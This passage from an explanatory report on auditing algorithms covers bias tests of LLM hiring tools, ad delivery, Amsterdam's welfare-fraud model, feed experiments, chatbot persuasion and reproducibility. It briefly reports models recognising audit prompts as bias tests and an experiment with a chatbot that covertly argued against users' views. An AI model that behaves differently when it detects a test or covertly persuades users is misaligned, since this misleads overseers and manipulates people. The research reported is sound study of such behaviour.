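Some of their most useful results concern the audit itself. Candidates gained slightly from being first on the list, and this effect was at least about as large as any effect of race in the rankings. When the models ranked four identical applications with different names, they always declared a tie, and when asked what the request was for, they usually answered that it was a test of bias. They also declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby, so a tie didn't prove that they were hiding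 a preference. But the auditors could learn nothing from an obvious side-by-side test, so they had to rely on groups of applications that varied in quality.

In a check on the wording of the instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran nearly mistook a difference between applications for an effect of names. Black-sounding names seemed to lower scores by 0.32 points relative to white-sounding ones, but the black-sounding names were on weaker applications. When the applications were the same, the difference was 0.01 points.

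The direction of a bias can also depend on which output the auditor measures. In Gao and colleagues' callback test, GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.9 points. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked the same model, among others, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, and its estimates averaged $899 more for the male versions. Part of that gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" in the men's CVs and "empathetic" in the women's. When Keita and colleagues used the same adjectives for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models given the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four given the role of a senior expert. An employer who uses a model for both shortlisting and pay would need to test it for both.

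### What a name reveals

Critics of these tests object that a name signals more than race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that names can mix ancestry and class with wider cultural cues. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), researchers showed 30 names to four models and asked what each name suggested. All four models identified the intended race every time, but one classified 93% of the black-sounding names as lower in social status, while another classified none that way. If a system treats "Emily" and "Lakisha" differently, it could therefore be responding to race, class or how familiar the name is.

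First names can also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. Head and Metaxa describe an experiment by the economist Lahey, who sent employers CVs for women aged 35 to 62. Younger women were 42% to 46% more likely to be offered an interview. If the black-sounding names in an audit suggested older applicants than the white-sounding names, age discrimination could look like racial discrimination.

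A paired test that varies only the name can show that the name caused the difference, but an auditor needs further evidence to say that race did, because names can also suggest class. An applicant called Lakisha loses the interview whether the software reacted to her race or to the class it associates with her name. If black applicants are more likely to have such names, the practice still disadvantages them more in either case. To separate race from class, the auditor could compare names that suggest different races but the same class and age. The auditor could also add other signals of race, such as membership of a black professional society, though each may also signal something besides race.

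Some software reacts to any change in a text, so it may react to a new name whatever race or gender the name suggests. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that match CVs to jobs can react as strongly to edits unrelated to race or gender as to edits that change them. An auditor should therefore include a placebo, such as swapping one white man's name for another's. If the placebo moves the results as much as the change of race does, the audit has shown that the tool is unreliable but has not shown that it is racially biased.

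### Separating the platform from the advertiser

An auditor can place an advertisement on a social network but cannot choose exactly who sees it. The advertiser selects an audience, and the platform then holds an auction for each ad space that weighs both the advertisers' bids and the user's predicted interest. If a job advertisement reaches mostly men, the advertiser may have targeted men, the platform may have predicted that men would respond, or more men may have been online that day. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that rival advertisers can also cause the difference. A competitor that targets only women raises the price of reaching them, so an advertiser who bids the same for everyone reaches mostly men.

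*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) gave all the advertisements in a comparison the same target audience and changed one thing at a time, which ruled out targeting as the cause of differences in who saw them. When only the budget changed, the same advertisement reached an audience that was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one. Content had a larger effect than budget. With identical targeting, advertisements for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was up to 90% male, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was up to 85% female.

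To test whether the platform was only responding to men and women clicking on different advertisements, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images over 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image data. Facebook continued to deliver the two kinds of advertisement differently. Since users could not tell the images apart, their reactions could not explain the difference, and the likely cause was Facebook's automatic classification of the images.

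Facebook could still have replied that more men than women are qualified for lumber work, and US law lets employers take genuine job requirements into account. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to answer that defence. They advertised two jobs to the same audience at the same time, choosing jobs with similar requirements but different proportions of men and women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but most Domino's drivers are men and most Instacart drivers are women.

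Suppose the Domino's advertisement reaches an audience that is 60% male and the Instacart one an audience that is 45% male. A shortage of women online or high bids from other advertisers who want to reach women would affect both advertisements, and the two jobs require much the same qualifications. The 15-point difference therefore points to the platform's delivery algorithm, which may have learned who usually does each job. Imana and colleagues found such differences on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

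The design shows that the delivery algorithm treats similar jobs differently, but it does not show who is responsible. An advertiser can ask the platform to maximize views or clicks, and asking for clicks may skew the audience if men and women respond at different rates. Imana and colleagues say it may be unclear whether the law would then hold the advertiser or the platform responsible.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) later adapted paired advertisements to check a platform's fixes. Missing demographic data remain an obstacle. Facebook did not report the race of an advertisement's audience when Ali and colleagues ran their study, and LinkedIn reported neither age nor gender in 2021. Some newer audits, including one cited in *Into the Unknown* (2026), infer the missing attributes. Wrong guesses tend to make a gap between groups look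 smaller. If two groups are the same size and the auditor mislabels 10% of each at random, a true gap of 10 points will look like 8.

### Simulated users with a life story

A traditional sock puppet has few personal details, perhaps an age, a gender and a short list of interests, but language models can supply many more. In *Why am I seeing this* (2024), researchers used them to generate a weekly schedule and a browsing history for each simulated user, so that people could change a personal attribute and see how the recommended content changed. A simulated user with this much detail can search for trainers on Tuesday and read about knee injuries on Friday, as a real runner might, and may trigger personalisation that a simpler account would not.

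The added detail makes it harder to isolate a cause. If a model writes one life story for a man and another for a woman, it may give them different jobs, hobbies and shopping habits, and the auditor cannot tell which difference the platform responded to. Using the same story for both and changing only the stated gender restores the paired test. But a platform that infers gender from behaviour may treat the two accounts alike, and the audit would miss any discrimination based on that inference.

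The model's stereotypes may also affect the results. *Auditing a Moving Target* used GPT-4o to generate its founders' names so that they would reflect a model's associations, and it acknowledges that it did not check how people perceive those names. In a simulated user, such associations could shape a whole browsing history. An audit might then show how a platform treats a language model's idea of a pensioner, which may differ from how it treats real pensioners. Auditors could test this by comparing what the simulated pensioners see with records donated by real ones. Until they do, it remains uncertain whether adding detail to simulated users makes them more accurate.

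## How can an audit get from a system's outputs to effects on people?

A paired test can show that a name lowers a CV's score, but the lower score harms the applicant only if someone acts on it. The vendor's product turns scores into a shortlist, and a recruiter decides whether to follow it. To make a claim about effects on people, an auditor must trace the effect through each of these steps, with separate evidence for each.

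| Step | In hiring | Evidence an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model scores a CV | Paired tests and the scores of real applicants |
| Product | The software turns scores into a shortlist | Tests of the whole product with the employer's own settings |
| Human decision | A recruiter chooses whom to interview | Records of what the tool recommended and what the recruiter did |
| Outcome for a person | The applicant gets the job or doesn't | Follow-up of applicants, and of similar people who did not face the tool |
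| Effect on a population | Women hold fewer jobs in an industry | Data from many employers over several years |

A bias can disappear or arise at any of these steps. A biased score does no harm if the recruiter interviews everyone anyway. Recruiters can also introduce discrimination when the score is unbiased. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 equally qualified black applicants. Recruiters interview all 80, but also interview 10 white and 2 black applicants whom the tool rejected. The interview rates are then 50% and 42%, although the tool recommended both groups at the same rate.

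Employers can also get different impact ratios from the same tool, because the ratio can change with the cut-off. Suppose the tool rates 20 of 100 men "excellent" and 30 "good", and 10 of 100 women "excellent" and 40 "good". An employer who interviews everyone rated good or better will interview 50 men and 50 women, an impact ratio of 1. One who interviews only the excellent candidates will interview 20 men and 10 women, a ratio of 0.5. If the vendor's audit used only one of these cut-offs, it would mislead the employer who used the other.

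### Parts from several vendors

Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that hiring software is especially hard to audit because several companies supply its parts. One vendor may provide the parser that extracts jobs and dates from a CV, another may provide the model that ranks applicants, and the employer may set the cut-off. Each part can look unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination when combined with the others.

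Suppose a parser misreads one entry in 5% of CVs, for men and women alike, so it passes a test of equal accuracy. The mistakes mostly affect addresses in men's CVs but employment dates in women's, because more of the women have had career breaks. The ranking model passes its own test too, because it gives men and women with the same experience the same score. But when it receives the parser's output, it underrates nearly 5% of the women and hardly any of the men.

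Such a gap is hard to trace because each company sees only its own part. The employer is legally responsible but usually cannot inspect the model, and the vendor may not know how the employer set it up. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend testing the parts separately and together. They also want companies to log the software version, the cut-off and any manual override for each decision.

Their paper reviews research and law and contains no new measurements, so it does not establish how often such interactions occur. Their claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated, seems too strong. An employer can send paired CVs through the finished product and compare the shortlists without knowing how any part works, although finding the cause of any difference would still require the vendors' help.

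### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Most fairness tests take place before a system is in use, and auditors rarely get to compare the results with what happens afterwards. An exception is Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam developed from 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives a technical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the history.

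Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city therefore decided to count the model as fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each person and leaving out gender, nationality and age.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, who had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

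To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had real problems, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among people whose applications were fine, it did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

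In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding real problems. The city ended the pilot that November.

The excess investigations were partly predictable. Over half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose a model catches 70% of problem applications and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If half the applications have problems, 78% of those it flags have problems. If only 7% of 1,000 applications have problems, it flags 235, and 21% of those have problems.

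Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but that doesn't explain why the bias reversed. The applicants may have changed since 2022, and the city admitted that its staff judged subjectively what deserved investigation. Chance may also have contributed, since some groups were small among the 1,600 applications.

The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. Pulitzer Center describes a human check alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers. Without a parallel check, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the applicants.

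### Experiments on social media feeds

A randomised experiment provides the comparison that Amsterdam may have lacked. Researchers assign people at random to different versions of a system and then measure what happens to them.

Academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran several such experiments around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the usual algorithm. According to Iyer's summary in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the chronological feed on Facebook raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half, but had no significant effect on polarization or political knowledge.

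Related experiments also changed what people saw without measurably changing their views. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes. An auditor who examined only the feeds in these experiments could easily have predicted political effects that the surveys did not detect.

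The chronological-feed study was later disputed because it did not report 63 temporary changes that Meta made to its algorithm during the experiment to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Using separate Meta data, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that untrustworthy sources' share of news views in the algorithmic feed fell by about 24% after the election.

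Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the temporary changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, Meta's normal algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

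The lottery still allows a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were in late 2020. The study's external validity is in doubt because Meta ran a different algorithm at most other times. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that another ranking system might give different results. But Meta has cited the study as evidence that its platforms have less political influence than many people assume, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*.

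Another reason for caution is that switching a feed algorithm on and switching it off may not have comparable effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 users. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president. Among the 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect.

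The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Users who switched to it began following conservative activists, while those who left it kept following the same accounts. Meta's experiment switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it, so the experiment could have missed an effect that had already occurred.

However, X users had chosen their original feeds, and people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithmic one. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not rule out that differences in personality contributed to it. People who had to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often (22.7% against 20.9%). The researchers adjusted for this and found that it did not explain the effects.

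Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension. The participants used X normally for three days. For the next week, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

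Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than those with an unaltered feed, and users who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both margins of error extended almost to zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on 9,386 people and also found that reranking could reduce polarization. These experiments show how a feed can affect people when researchers target particular content. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm and found no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

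### Persuasion in a study and in daily use

Research on chatbots shows a similar difference between what a system can do and what happens when people use it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for charity.

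*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

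Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow the margin, but the true covert effect could still be close to zero.

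*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. If 5% of voters chose to have an openly persuasive conversation and it moved them by 21 points, opinion across the electorate would move by only about 1 point. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations.

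That is a good argument about open persuasion, but the covert result is an average that includes people who seldom mentioned the policy, so a chatbot that steered conversations towards politics might have more effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. But a shift of a point or two would be hard to spot among everything else that influences an election, so the lack of visible cases is weak evidence that there is no effect.

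### When auditors cannot randomise

Auditors often cannot assign people at random because a system is already in use or its owner refuses. They can sometimes find a comparison that comes close to random assignment.

If a tool forwards everyone who scores 70 or more, an auditor can compare the job offers of applicants who scored 69 and 70. These applicants are probably much alike, so a difference in their offers is likely to come from the tool's decision. This method, called regression discontinuity, measures the effect only for people near the cut-off, and it fails if recruiters can raise a favoured applicant's score past it.

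Auditors can also compare changes in offices that adopted a tool with changes in offices that did not. Suppose women's share of interviews falls from 40% to 34% in offices with the tool and from 41% to 39% in offices without it. The first fall is 6 percentage points and the second is 2, so the tool's estimated effect is a fall of 4 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the tool, women's share would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That is doubtful if, for example, offices adopted the tool because they were struggling to recruit.

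When a change reaches everyone at once, auditors have no unaffected group to compare against. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* examined three changes to Facebook's feed by predicting from other data what would have happened without them. The 2026 study found an immediate and lasting effect on the share of posts that were political, but the volume of political posts changed by less than 1%. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and an election or news event at the same time as a change could distort it.

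### Outcomes that nobody observes

An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Similarly, Amsterdam's training data recorded results only for people the city had decided to investigate. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect one group, the model could have learned the same bias.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, a hiring tool rejects 800, and the employer hires the other 200, of whom 160 do well. The auditor wants to know what share of the capable applicants the tool rejected. If none of the 800 rejected applicants would have done well, the answer is 0%. If all of them would have, it is 800 ÷ 960, or 83%. The employer's records are consistent with either answer.

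The best remedy is to accept some rejected applicants at random. If the employer also hired 50 randomly chosen rejects and 20 did well, the auditor could estimate that about 320 of the 800 rejected applicants were capable. The tool would then have rejected about 320 of 480 capable applicants, or 67%, with a margin of error from roughly 57% to 73%. Few employers would hire 50 people this way, but many could interview them, which would at least show how recruiters rated them.

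When cases go to human reviewers at random, auditors can instead compare strict reviewers with lenient ones. Outcomes for the additional people whom lenient reviewers approve show how some of the people whom strict reviewers rejected would have done. The comparison still provides no information about people whom every reviewer rejects.

### Effects that spread, come late or are rare

Most experiments assume that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. Statisticians call it interference when it does. Suppose 200 people compete for 20 jobs, and a new tool helps a randomly chosen half of them write applications. If 14 of the people with the tool get jobs and 6 of those without it do, the tool seems to raise the chance of getting a job by 8 percentage points. But there are still only 20 jobs, so giving everyone the tool might change nothing.

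Social networks have the same problem. Iyer notes that people with a chronological feed in Meta's experiment had friends who still used the algorithm, so it could still influence them through those friends' posts. Researchers can reduce interference by assigning whole towns or groups of friends to the same version, but this requires many more people. They can also model the platform. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) does this to estimate how effects change as a new feed reaches more users. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about whom users see and respond to.

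Diakopoulos notes that some effects become visible only over a long period. Three months may be too short to detect a change in polarization, but the product may no longer exist by the end of a five-year study. Detecting rare harms requires very large samples. If a trial of 5,000 people finds no cases of a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000. At that rate, a platform with a billion users would harm 600,000 of them. To study rare harms, auditors can collect incident reports and compare the people harmed with similar people who were not, to see whether those harmed had used the system more.

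### Objections to experimenting on people

Field experiments can harm the people who take part. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, users who saw more hostile posts reported feeling about 5 points angrier and 4 points sadder on a 100-point scale while using X. The researchers could reply that participants had consented and that the effect on emotions was no longer significant in the final survey. Platforms also change their feeds constantly without measuring the effect on users' attitudes, so avoiding experiments does not protect people from untested changes.

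Asking for consent can skew an experiment's sample, because volunteers may be unusual. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to Meta's experiment on reshared posts agreed to take part. Fully informed consent is also hard to get for a covert test, since telling people exactly what will happen would spoil the test.

Consent is even harder when people depend on the system. In 2022, an advisory council that included Amsterdam welfare recipients called for Smart Check to stop. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Supporters replied that caseworkers were biased too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff and said improvement requires trial and error. But the errors would harm applicants, whose representatives had objected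 to the experiment.

Amsterdam's first test revealed a large bias without affecting any applicant's benefits. This suggests that discrimination can sometimes be detected before it occurs, although Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really determine it afterwards. Running a system silently alongside the existing process should therefore come before a live trial. A silent run cannot show how staff will respond to the system's advice, so some live testing may still be necessary, preferably with a small group and an agreed stopping point.

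The remaining objection is cost. Amsterdam estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year, so the spending was reasonable if the model had a fair chance of working. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, wondered whether spending the money on staff to contact people in person would have done more good. An auditor can keep costs down by testing only the steps that are in doubt. If an employer's records already show that recruiters interview nearly everyone on the shortlist and hardly anyone else, a paired test of the whole product will give a good estimate of the effect on interviews.

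## Can another team get the same result?

A finding is easier to believe if a second team can reproduce it. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia tried to reproduce two sock-puppet audits of TikTok, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). They report in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) that the work took about nine person-months over five months, and that several of the main findings had changed.

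### Rerunning the TikTok audits

The original audits tested which user actions most influence TikTok's For You page, its main stream of recommended videos. Mosnar's team ran bots in pairs, each with a new account. The control bot watched every video in the same way, while the personalised bot did one thing differently, such as watching some videos for longer, liking videos about food or pets, following creators or connecting from another country. Each bot went through 250 videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart.

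The team had hoped to reuse the earlier code. Boeker and Urman had published their code, but it lacked essential parts, including the description of its database. The link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code no longer worked. The papers also omitted details such as how long the bots should watch each video in some tests.

TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the project, so the team had to keep rewriting the bots. TikTok also banned five bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the team could not run the audit. The team suspects that its proxy servers, which make a bot appear to be in a chosen country, led to the bans, because some servers were not where the supplier said they were.

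The feeds of bots that behaved identically were only about 10% similar by hashtag, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's study. The earlier studies had found that following a creator affected recommendations most, but this time watching videos did. Other results held up. About 36% of the videos matched the bots' interests, within the 30% to 50% that Vombatkere and colleagues had reported.

The change from following to watching may not be real. After the audit, the team used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of the bots' activity. The viewing histories were almost exactly right, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, while those made in the mobile app appeared as expected. So TikTok's algorithm may not have used the bots' likes and follows, in which case the audit did not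 test their influence.

The results also depended on how the team measured personalisation. One measure counted a fall in average views as a sign of personalisation, on the assumption that personalised feeds move towards niche videos. By that measure, watching randomly chosen videos for longer seemed to reduce personalisation, because average views fell by only 2% for the bots that did this, compared with 37% for their controls. When personalisation was measured by hashtag similarity, watching was the strongest influence on it.

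The measured effect of location also depended on how similarity was measured. A strict measure used the share of hashtags that two videos had in common, and by that measure most feeds from other countries were roughly a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. A lenient measure counted two videos as similar if any of their hashtags matched, and it put similarity at about 65% across countries and 80% to 90% within the United States.

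### Sources of variation and the noise floor

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, a study of how to make machine-learning experiments easier to rerun, describe a repeated measurement with a simple equation:

Y = μ + D + ε

Y is the result a team gets, and μ is the average result that the intended procedure would give. D is the shift caused by departing from that procedure, and ε is random variation. Extra runs average out ε but leave D unchanged. For example, if TikTok's website ignores likes, using a thousand bots instead of ten will make the result more precise but just as misleading.

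On a live platform, μ can also change between audits. The table lists the main reasons two teams might get different results and a way to check for each.

| Source of difference | Example from the TikTok audits | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the system | Identical bots see different videos | Run several identical bots at the same time |
| Changed content | The first bots looked for videos of a sports event that was long over by 2025 | Track how often a topic appears in the control bots' feeds |
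| Changed algorithm | Longer viewing may now have more influence | Compare personalised bots with controls at each date, after checking the other causes |
| Changed interface | The website may not register likes | Repeat the actions in the app and request the platform's records |
| Auditors' choices | Strict and lenient measures give different gaps | Apply each reasonable measure to the same data |

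Without a record of the videos that the earlier bots saw, Mosnar's team could not separate changes in content from changes in the algorithm.

Auditors can run pairs of identical bots to measure the noise floor, which is the difference to expect between feeds when the auditor has changed nothing. Suppose identical bots' feeds are only 10% similar, and a bot that lingers on cooking videos gets a feed 8% similar to its control's. The estimated effect of lingering is then 2 percentage points. Without the identical pairs, an auditor might attribute the whole 92% difference to lingering.

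Even those 2 points could be due to chance. When Mosnar's team compared control bots with the same setup from different tests, the similarity averaged 11% but ranged from 2% to 28%, so one control pair is not enough. An auditor could run 19 control pairs alongside the cooking pair. If lingering had no effect, the cooking pair would be the least similar of the 20 only one time in 20, which matches the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

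Mosnar's team repeated some tests with new accounts and reached the same conclusions. The audit was therefore reasonably repeatable over a few weeks, but these repeat tests provide little evidence of whether its findings will hold in three years.

### Repeating a test of a language model

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. But *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero, identical requests produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with the open model Llama 3.1 8B. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch can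 slightly alter the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different machines.

Two answers can differ in wording but contain the same decision, so auditors need to measure the baseline variation in decisions as well as in text. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models at temperature zero whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. It phrased each question in five equivalent ways, and in 17.1% of cases a model's answer changed at least once.

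An AI system can give different answers to the same request, so some answers that change after rewording would have changed anyway. Gan and colleagues compared three differently worded requests with three identical ones. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical ones, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording could be noise.

Auditors can reduce this problem without collecting more responses. Gan and colleagues built 360 prompt templates that varied in task, role, tone and wording, and treated a model's average score across all of them as the correct one. An audit that used a single template for 200 responses missed that score by 10.6 points on average. Spreading 200 responses at random across templates and statements reduced the error to 1.9 points. The researchers chose the prompts behind the average score, so it may still differ from the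 model's behaviour with real users.

Auditors also use language models to grade other models' answers, and these graders can be just as sensitive to wording. In a small test of two graders on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording the instructions reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) cites earlier work in which formatting changes alone moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

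Other findings hold when the questions are reworded. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested six models with three alternative wordings and ruled out the original wording as the cause of the demographic bias it found. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) paraphrased its questions about images and got broadly consistent fairness results, with a few large exceptions. Rewording probably changes mostly borderline answers, which would leave a large gap between groups in place but could erase or reverse a small one. An auditor can only find out whether a result depends on the wording by trying several wordings.

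### Models that change or disappear

A language model can also change without its users knowing. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve models) every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes. They sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared batches of replies from different dates. They shuffled the replies between two batches many times and checked how often the shuffled batches differed as much as the real ones, to test whether the difference was larger than noise.

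Monitoring one endpoint this way would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on a large model marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduced a method that doesn't need them and applied it to 131 endpoints. Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a detected change may not affect bias. A detected change is therefore a reason to rerun an audit, but it doesn't prove that the earlier result is out of date.

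Providers often offer models under both aliases and pinned version names. An alias such as "deepseek-chat" can point to different models over time, while a pinned version is meant to stay fixed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that "deepseek-chat" had pointed to ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine providers they examined offered versioned names, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in the provider's safety tests. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this, because it only reduces variation between outputs from the same version. Better verification is feasible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents.

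Two auditors could also test the same model under the same name and get different results because they accessed it through different services. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models that are absent from OpenAI's own service.

Providers eventually withdraw their models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found that 20,575 used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34.3% of these 20,575 had used at least one model that was no longer available, and 71.6% had used at least one that was either withdrawn or due to be. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version.

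Medical research has the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that 42% of the model mentions it studied involved a model that had been retired by publication or would be within two years. The study searched only abstracts, which often omit the exact model version. An audit can become impossible to rerun even sooner. Four of the eight models tested in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) became unavailable a month after testing.

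*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined software-engineering studies and found that retired models were the only obstacle to reproducing results that was specific to language models. The others were familiar problems, such as incomplete files, poor documentation and faulty code.

Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model, so it stays available even if its developer retires it. But an auditor who wants to know how a commercial hiring tool treats applicants has to test that tool, whatever model it uses.

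### Discrimination-hacking

Audits can also fail to reproduce because someone picked the most favourable result. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn that a company may search through many models until one looks fair on a particular sample. They call this d-hacking (discrimination-hacking), after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Companies can do this without meaning to deceive anyone.

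Black and colleagues demonstrated the problem with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates, using ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points, about twice that of the others. But on one of the ten splits, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A company could make logistic regression look like the fairest model by reporting only that split.

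An unfair tool is likely to pass a fairness test at least once if a company repeats the test enough times. Suppose the tool has a 30% chance of passing on any one sample. If the company tries ten independent samples, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

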